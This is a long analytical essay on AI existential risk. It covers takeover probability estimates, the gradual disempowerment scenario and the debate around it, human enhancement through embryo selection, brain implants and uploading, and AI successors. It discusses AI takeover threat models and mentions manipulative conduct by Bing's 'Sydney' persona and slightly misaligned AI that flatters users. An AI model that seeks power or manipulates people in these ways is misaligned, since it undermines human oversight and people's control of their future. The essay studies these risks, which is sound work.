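| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |

Hinton's figure could be lower than another person's estimate of takeover risk even if the two agreed about everything, because people might survive a takeover. Christiano's figures are the most alarming in the table because he assigns about the same risk to a period of one to three years as Carlsmith did to half a century.

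### Whether the numbers are guesses

Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that Hinton's 10 per cent figure was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Some people who estimate the risk would partly agree. Christiano told his audience in Toronto that any number was a subjective opinion, because he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he is thinking about. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

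Bias is a further problem. Carlsmith worries that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it. Infobae cites the technology site Gizmodo, which commented that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, but thought it cynical to consider only that. Huang also had a financial interest, since Nvidia's profits depend on companies continuing to buy chips for AI.

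Carlsmith defends using numbers on the grounds that a phrase like "significant risk" may mean 1 per cent to one reader and 30 per cent to another. Numbers at least let people find out where they disagree. Someone who rejects his 5 per cent can say which premise he gives too high a probability and why, and evidence can then count for or against that premise. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it gives no reason to trust the total to within a factor of ten. Christiano's estimate rose from 4 to about 10 per cent in two months, and it could fall again as quickly.

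The risk could still be large even if the estimates are guesses. The lack of a model or a record of similar cases undermines a confident estimate of 0.1 per cent as much as it undermines a higher one. Companies still have to decide whether to train the next system, and Carlsmith points out that such decisions are bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast.

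## Gradual loss of human influence to AI

People might also lose control of their future without any AI system seeking power, by handing over one task after another. Carlsmith and Christiano fear takeovers by machines pursuing goals nobody gave them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a future in which AI systems mostly do the jobs people give them. Companies and governments use these systems because they are cheaper and better than human workers, and eventually people have little say in anything important.

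Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. Economies, cultures and states can't work without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and more or less willing to take part. Even the worst regimes in history needed people to run them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that could do without people. If AI replaced human work, institutions would depend less on people, and some of the deliberate controls would weaken too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

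### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national income, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, a share that has changed little for over a century. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Somebody in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and can afford it by earning a living too.

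Earlier machines didn't break this circle because each took over a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Someone still has to know which sum to do on a calculator. AI may take over that judgement as well, which would leave people no better job to move to. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) describes a hypothetical hammer company where robots make hammers far faster than the line workers and AI agents run the business side.

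Competition would make it hard for the hammer company to refuse. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions also add to the cost of employing people but not of using software. If students expect AI to do a job by the time they qualify, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need AI to do it. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that an OpenAI employee gave at Harvard in late 2026 in a personal capacity, argues that managers and owners have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel" if human involvement only slows a business down.

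Wages might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but their share of economic power shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. The first can turn into the second. Suppose the economy produces 100 units today and people control all the spending. After a long AI boom it produces 10,000, and people receive 200 of that from investments or government payments. They are twice as rich as before but relatively disempowered, because they direct only 2 per cent of spending. The rest goes on data centres and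 whatever else AI systems demand. If AI-run businesses also want the land and energy that people live on, they may bid up the price of food and heating. If those prices rose tenfold, people's doubled income would buy only a fifth as much food and heating as before. People could then be cold and hungry even though excellent entertainment was almost free.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and beliefs that compete to spread, much as organisms do. So far, these ideas, habits and beliefs have all needed human hosts. Useful ones, such as recipes or money, often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ones spread too, but an idea that ruined its believers usually disappeared along with their community. Boudry's point about parasites and their hosts relies on a similar limit.

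If AI systems can also create ideas, pass them on and act on them, the limit no longer holds. An ideology hostile to people could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes called itself "Sydney" and behaved like a moody, occasionally manipulative person. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so developers ended up training later models on text about Sydney. Models from other companies then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character lasted partly because models can easily reproduce it.

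People have good reasons to let AI into their cultural lives. An AI companion is endlessly patient, unlike friends and relatives, and AI can cheaply make songs and stories to suit each listener. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, although they remain marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, machines would make most culture for other machines, or AI-made content would become so compelling that it could reliably override people's judgement. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and one chatbot personality is weak evidence of how a whole culture would evolve.

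### The state and its revenue

States have always depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this dependence did much to make governments responsive. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken that check. Laws might also become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help if AI drafted and interpreted them.

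The change in a government's incentives is easiest to see in its taxes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government raises 100 units a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on profits. A school programme that costs 10 a year and eventually raises wages by a fifth would bring in an extra 16 a year in tax, so it would pay for itself even if ministers didn't care about children. Now suppose that years later AI does most of the work, and the government raises 95 from the profits of AI companies and 5 from wages. The same programme would bring in only 1 a year, so it would no longer pay for itself.

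Protest loses force in the same way. A general strike that halved everyone's wages for a year would once have cost the treasury 40 in wage taxes alone, but would now cost it 2.5. Ministers can still fund schools because they care about children or want to win elections, but the government would no longer lose money by closing them. If the government also pays everyone an income out of its AI revenue, citizens rely for their living on a state that hardly needs them.

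Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their people. The comparison supports the direction of the argument but not its full extent. Norway has stayed a democracy despite its large oil revenue, so dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a government accountable. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay tax.

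### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can do harm as well as correct failures. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Similarly, a company that replaced its workers with AI could spend some of the extra profit on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and a friendlier public, and then replace more workers.

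Remedies can also move the problem from one institution to another. Redistributing AI profits protects people from the market but makes them more dependent on the state. Letting the state police AI-made culture gives officials power over how citizens understand the world. Giving voters more direct control of the state makes it more vulnerable to AI-made culture's influence on voters. None of this requires an AI system to scheme. The process resembles Bostrom's 2004 outsourcing scenario, except that the people handing over the work are biological and might survive.

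The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers another gradual account, which contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms that Kasirzadeh expects to accumulate: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. In her account, a society could survive any one of these harms, but together they weaken it until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. An attack on the power grid, for instance, is much more dangerous in a country where many people have lost their jobs and nobody believes official announcements.

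Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a breakdown that everybody would notice. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy may grow and public services may run well, so people could lose their influence without any alarming event.

### Whether people would keep their wealth and their tastes

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people would lose their wages but not their property. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, copying will drive those wages down towards the cost of running them, as with Bostrom's uploads, and governments could tax whatever is left. Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with the wealth. He considers this a serious danger, but a different one from all humans losing control.

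Kulveit replied that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, so people would depend more on the state in an economy without wages. One of his co-authors added that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Owners can also invest in the wrong assets when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument about the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

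The co-author also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another commenter answered that the law bars AI systems from investing at least as strictly. That seems right, so the restriction explains how rich investors could pull ahead of everyone else, but not how AI could pull ahead of rich investors. Davidson therefore has the stronger argument about large owners. But people with no savings would depend on the state once their wages stopped.

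Davidson argued that consumers with money would decide what culture AI systems produced. People exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others, including the next generation, would copy those who flourished. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what consumers want. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with hardly any money, which he said influence right-wing American opinion and even Elon Musk, the world's richest man. Davidson replied that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power and influence, and that a fashion that kept him constantly on his phone would not spread.

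Copying people who flourish helps protect against harms that show up in individual lives, such as addiction, but much less against a loss that everyone shares. If executives who let AI make their decisions get richer than those who don't, people who copy the successful will hand over more decisions to AI, and each of them may be better off for years while human influence declines.

### Whether leaders could lose control too

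Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the few dozen people who run the governments of the United States and China and the leading AI companies would be displaced. If AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people responsible for it want, those leaders can ask a truthful superintelligent adviser whether they are about to lose power. They would have every reason to act on a warning, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

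Kulveit thinks this picture overstates how much control leaders have. A president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves them, and a government's AI systems would probably follow the institution's interests too. He compares such leaders to the British king, who has no say in how taxes collected in his name are spent. If the systems obeyed one president personally instead, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight this.

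A commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. On this account, the monarchy's decline looks more like a takeover, with some violence at the start and peaceful surrender afterwards. This is a good objection, but the commenter also conceded that some aristocrats gave up power because writers such as Voltaire had persuaded them, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI-made culture.

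One of the paper's co-authors suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleased afterwards. Once a few leaders took such deals, their rivals would have to do the same to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

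Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the gradual disempowerment argument holds even if AI does what its developers want and approve. He thinks it fails only if alignment means something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Even under the first definition, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake.

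Davidson then tries to build the best case for the other side, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies and several rival blocs develop AI that doesn't seek power but is slightly misaligned. Anyone who wants to compete must use systems that return a tiny benefit to their owner and spend the other 99 per cent of resources on things of no value to humans. People adopt ideologies that justify this and come to prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Davidson considers the scenario coherent but unlikely. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI researchers could work on the problem as events unfolded. A co-author replied that safe systems may perform much worse than unsafe ones, in which case competition would stop people from using the solution even after somebody found it.

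Davidson's objections make it much less likely that *every* human loses control. Most people still could, since he agrees that states may stop caring about citizens whose labour they don't need. If a few dozen people ran the world permanently, that could also be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, as her example of an unshakeable dictatorship shows.

### Whether people would resist

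Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out organised opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in both accounts makes the danger worse. Yet people respond to what they think is happening to them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included strikes by writers, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did.

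Jedlička expects society to divide between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on the technology, and a movement against it. Countries would also differ, since the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. He coins the term "social singularity" for a rupture that comes before superintelligence, when people expect it strongly enough to change what governments and companies do. Those changes could then prevent the disempowerment that people had predicted.

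This objection is persuasive against the idea that human influence would decline smoothly, but it bears less on how the decline would end. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes and revolts get weaker as employers and armies need fewer people. Opposition in the next few years could therefore achieve much more than the same opposition after most work had gone to machines. Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and international agreements, though they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

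### What would make the loss permanent

Losing influence to AI is an existential catastrophe only if people can't get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to restore it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. People can keep their influence without supervising every action or understanding every system, as long as they can still challenge decisions and change the goals and rules that AI systems follow.

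If AI diagnoses every patient in a hospital that still employs doctors who could take over, the staff have delegated a task and can take it back within a week. If no one has trained as a doctor for 40 years, taking it back would be slow and expensive, and patients would die in the meantime, but a determined country could still reopen its medical schools. The loss of human influence becomes permanent only if something keeps the schools closed, such as a government that no longer answers to anyone.

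People would lose the means they normally use to correct mistakes, which Kulveit and colleagues offer as a reason to expect the loss of influence to be permanent. Voters who rely on AI for their news may not see the problem, and workers who are no longer needed can't put pressure on employers by striking. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. Showing that people have little influence at some date doesn't show that they could never recover it, even if they have gone a long time without doing so.

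Relative disempowerment, like absolute disempowerment, could meet the condition. On the human-centred reading, it makes no difference whether humans live comfortably. On the value-centred reading, much depends on how the AI systems use the other 98 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect much of it to be used for calculations that mean nothing to humans, which would be an enormous waste unless the systems running them had good lives.

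### Signs of delegation in late 2026

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human influence directly. Economists could track the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Others could track how much popular content people still create, or how complicated laws have become.

Two other measures can track how much work people have handed over to AI, but neither can show that the transfer is irreversible. An AI company can estimate how much of its own research its systems lead, and economists can compare the employment of young people in jobs that AI can do with that of their peers. A rise in AI-led research would show that people were delegating some of the work that matters most for the future, but managers might still be able to reassign the work or stop it. The company would also not be a neutral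 judge of its own systems. A fall in hiring of young workers would be worrying because people who never get a first job don't acquire the skills to take the work back. But hiring also falls in recessions, and governments can still respond to unemployment with training, taxes or new rules.

Some industry leaders have noticed where delegation could lead. The lecturer at Harvard called the end of human primacy a "silent consensus" because people in technology seldom say that they expect it. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, openly rejected the idea. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote on X, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, and he criticised colleagues who treat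 superintelligence as inevitable. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that he posted days after the announcement of Claude's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which nobody had yet checked.

Wang's post gives Davidson some support, because it shows that at least one powerful person sees the danger and doesn't want it. It is less clear what Wang will do about it. He wants "the whole industry" to leave its default path, which suggests he doesn't think one company can do so alone. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, noted that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Wang did point out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to customers instead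 of self-improving AI.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. American voters could still elect people who would try to restrict AI, though Congress might not pass the bill and a ban might not work.

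## Enhancing humans to keep pace with AI

People could try to keep up with AI by becoming more capable themselves, instead of holding it back. They might have more intelligent children, connect their brains to computers, or upload their minds. All of these could come too late. The more radical ones could also end with something other than humans in charge, the outcome they are meant to prevent.

### The case for smarter people first

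Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement could reduce many existential risks at once, and Slate quotes him as saying there is a strong case for pursuing it "as vigorously as possible". He calculates that a 1 per cent improvement in mental performance would hardly show in one person, but that giving it to all of the world's 10 million scientists would speed up research about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. Smarter people might also make fewer disastrous mistakes and recognise dangers that nobody today can understand.

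In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. They suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, since these people might then work out how to give an AI system the goals its developers intend. Similarly, Chalmers's first maxim for handling an intelligence explosion is to create human-based AI before any other kind, if possible, because it would start with roughly human values.

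Without a halt, the argument is much weaker. People making AI more powerful would get the same 1 per cent gain as people trying to make it safe, so both would speed up and the gap between them might not change.

### What embryo selection and editing can do

Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. Carl Shulman and Bostrom made the first well-known estimate of how much selecting embryos by this score could raise intelligence, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They calculated that picking the best of two would add about 4 IQ points on average, and the best of ten about 11.5.

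The expected gain is roughly

$$G = 15 \times m_n \times \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and $r^2$ is the share of IQ differences between people that the score explains. $m_n$ is how many standard deviations above the average the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The 2 is there because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings.

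| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 16% | 4.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to the bottom row, which no existing score comes near. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the scores then available. They also looked at 28 large families with adult children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of them.

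Genetic scores have improved since then. In October 2024, the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics, an American company, was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points. The formula gives about that for ten embryos and a score that explains 16 per cent of the differences in IQ. But the company was making a sales pitch, and there are reasons to expect less. Saskia Selzam and colleagues found in 2019 that scores for intelligence and school achievement are considerably worse at predicting differences between siblings, which are the ones that matter when choosing an embryo, than differences between families. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant.

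A gain of 5 IQ points would be hard to notice in one child, but across a population it would make very high scores much more common. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, about 1 in 260 would. But if only one birth in a hundred involved selection, the number of such people in that generation would rise by less than 2 per cent.

Much larger gains would require iterated embryo selection. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from those and repeat. Slate cites Bostrom and Shulman's estimate of up to 130 IQ points after ten rounds of picking one embryo in ten. That is nearly nine standard deviations, far beyond anyone whose DNA went into the scores, so no one knows whether the variants' effects would still add up in the same way. Researchers have bred mice from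 eggs grown from stem cells, but making human eggs this way is still experimental.

Parents could also have an embryo's genes edited. The scientist who created the first edited babies targeted a single gene, connected with HIV infection, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. Even so, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among the backers of Preventive, a company that studies embryo editing as a way to prevent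 inherited disease.

### How old the children would be

If a couple selects an embryo now, the child would be born in 2027. The table compares that child's age with AGI forecasts from the forecasting website Metaculus, as of July 2026, and from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May, publishing the results in June.

| Forecast | Date | Age of a child born in 2027 |
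|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | 1 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | 2047 | 20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2050 | 23 |

These forecasts use different standards. Metaculus counts a system as weakly general if it can pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. Its "first general AI system" must also pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a complicated model car. The institute's standard is higher in another way, because it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

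The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. Crudely combining that figure with the dates gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 on this definition. However, the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

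If the Metaculus forecasts are right, embryo selection is useless for preparing for AGI, because the children would still be in nursery or primary school when AGI arrives. Even on the slowest forecast in the table, the oldest would be just about finishing university. Iterated selection would not help much. If laboratories could start today and each round took six months, the children would be born in 2032 and turn 18 in 2050. Relying on smarter people to solve the problem would therefore require AI development to stop for about thirty years, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept.

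### More intelligence without better morals

A long halt would leave time for enhancement, but enhancement might make other dangers worse. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it is easier to do great harm than great good, since one person with a weapon can kill many others but can rarely save as many. As knowledge grows and spreads, more people become able to cause a catastrophe, and it takes only one who wants to. They concluded that faster scientific progress through cognitive enhancement might be bad unless people also became morally better, and that research into moral enhancement was urgent.

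Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation given the chance. If 1,000 people have the means, the probability that at least one of them would try is about 0.1 per cent, rising to 63 per cent if a million people have the means. These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation ignores police and defences, but it shows why making people slightly kinder on average would not be enough. Moral enhancement would have to reach almost everybody, including people who didn't want it.

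The philosopher John Harris replied that education and cognitive enhancement are the most promising ways to make people more moral. He thinks hatred of other races or religions rests partly on false beliefs and bad reasoning, which a more intelligent person could correct. Slate objects that some dangerous people reason well. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a Harvard-educated mathematician, and some violent environmentalists hold accurate beliefs about the damage humans do.

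Elizabeth Fenton gave what seems to me the better reply in 2010, in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance*.

Moral enhancement is itself a scientific problem, so slowing science down to wait for it could mean waiting forever. The plan to make AI safe would also need only a few thousand exceptional researchers rather than a more intelligent population, which would limit the number of people who might become another Ted Kaczynski. But even a group that small could do enormous damage if some of its members chose to build a superintelligence in secret.

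### Connecting brains to computers

Adults can have brain implants, so this route doesn't require waiting for children to grow up. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues for implants in Axios' *Elon Musk* with the same comparison to gorillas that Bostrom uses. "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind," he says in *Wiring the Brain for AI*, unless a fast connection lets people go along with it. Humans communicate at a few bits per second and AI could manage terabits, so for an AI, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree", as Fortune (2024) quotes him.

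In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He would rather have "one team" whose members all care about one another, and he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". It could involve electrodes, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks it has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel.

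Those examples weaken his argument. He describes algorithms that nobody fully understands and he found very hard to resist, which sounds more like losing control than joining a team. A fast connection to an AI system does not give the system its user's goals. If their goals differ, the connection may just give the system more influence over the user.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says brain-computer interfaces will rely on AI to infer a person's intentions from limited and noisy signals. The more the AI has to guess, the harder it will be to tell whether the person or the AI made a decision.

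Current brain implants are medical devices for people with paralysis. Vance's magazine story *The Merge* describes how Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his in January 2024, when a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. Some of the threads came out of place within weeks, and engineers had to change the software to restore his cursor control. That July, Musk predicted about a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Neuralink had 21 in January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by November the company counted more than 30, and that the FDA had allowed a later-stage trial but had not approved the implant itself.

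An able-bodied person with a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits per second on average. Several Neuralink patients have reached that range and one has exceeded 10, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In a separate trial, a participant reached 22 words a minute with errors in 1.6 per cent of words, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). These are wonderful results for people who cannot move their hands, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to get about the same speed as a mouse.

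Better hardware may not let people communicate much faster. Paradromics, another implant company, reports more than 200 bits per second in its own benchmark, which measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a patient can think of things to say. Even that is five billion times slower than a terabit per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing video games. If they are right, the limit is in the brain, and an implant would let Musk communicate no faster than he could by telephone.

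### The slow part of the system

Suppose a person and an AI system share a job, and the person does a tenth of the work. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster and the person stays the same, the job gets done

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/1000} \approx 9.9$$

times as fast. A competitor with no human part would be 1,000 times as fast. The owner of the merged system then has a good reason to give the person less to do, and eventually nothing, much as Bostrom's uploads outsource their minds one function at a time.

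For some years after computers beat the world chess champion, a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the best programs no longer gain much from human advice. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. These experiments used ordinary screens and keyboards, so a closer connection between people and AI might do better, but it would have to improve people's judgement as well as how fast they can communicate with the AI.

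One reply is that the human part doesn't need to be fast, because it can choose the goals and leave the work to the AI. A person can decide once a week what a company should try to achieve. This division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't require an implant, since people can state their goals out loud. The hard part is understanding what the system is doing well enough to notice when it has gone wrong. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that humans will need to fuse with machines for this reason, to keep their collective grasp on the world. However, no current implant improves a person's understanding, and Neuralink's Telepathy only translates brain signals into commands for a computer.

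### Whether an upload would be the same person

Uploading would replace the slow biological brain altogether. This is why Chalmers prefers integration to living beside AI as an inferior. He argued earlier that a gradual upload would stay conscious, but a conscious copy of someone is not necessarily that person.

He illustrates the problem with a man called Dave. If technicians scan Dave's brain without damaging it and run the result on a computer, there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is merely a copy when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. On this view, uploading that destroys the brain kills the person and leaves a digital twin behind.

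A gradual version suggests instead that Dave would survive. Suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the next 1 per cent seems no more likely to kill him than the first. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial, and there was no point at which he died. Perhaps he died by degrees, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be killing us too.

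The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive uploading, because the person would have to jump from one place to another without passing through the space between, and they say that objects don't move like that. Chalmers answers that universities do. Yale moved to New Haven in the eighteenth century, and could have done so by decree, without travelling along the road. He adds that a gradual upload involves no sudden jump, because each new part connects to a working brain. The Yale example is less convincing than the second point, because a university's survival doesn't raise questions about consciousness.

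Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and says he would be happy to do it, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload. Philosophers are divided on such cases. In a 2009 survey, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation into a body made of new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die.

The method he trusts may not be the first available. Many people expect destructive scanning to come first, and anyone trying to keep up with AI would be under pressure to use it instead of waiting for something safer. Even destructive uploading looks a long way off. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, around 600,000 times as many, and emulating a mind would take more than a wiring diagram. In his reply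 to critics, Chalmers allowed up to three centuries for a full human emulation on conservative assumptions, though he noted that others thought it possible within decades. If AGI arrives on any of the forecast dates, uploading will probably come afterwards, and only if the AI systems help with it or at least leave people free to develop it.

### Merging as another way to disappear

Even if the technology worked and arrived in time, Altman's good outcome would still mean the extinction of our species, according to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. The Nation (2026) similarly complains that he does not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long. Altman invited this criticism by writing that people can either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed) or work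 out what a successful merge looks like.

The objection is right about the species, but a species can end without anybody dying. If Dave survives his 100 months of gradual uploading, and everyone else does the same, *Homo sapiens* will be gone but all its former members will still be alive. Someone who cares mainly about the people could welcome that outcome, unlike an AI takeover that kills them all. But if gradual uploading does not preserve the person, everyone dies in both cases, even though the uploads would sincerely report that the operation had succeeded.

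Agar would refuse to merge with AI because he values human life as it is, and many others would refuse on religious grounds or because they didn't want brain surgery. These people would face both AI and merged humans running on the same hardware. Integration would not help them unless the merged people chose to protect them. The fears of Annas and colleagues about two kinds of human would also apply, and the gap between the two would be much wider.

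## Whether replacement by AI successors would be a catastrophe

Some people expect AI to replace humans and would not try to stop it, and a few look forward to it. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe are compatible with this view. Greaves, for example, allows that AI could replace *Homo sapiens* without any catastrophe. Defenders of replacement often conflate three claims that can be held independently: that it is inevitable, that causing it would be permissible, and that it would be good.

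### Machines as descendants

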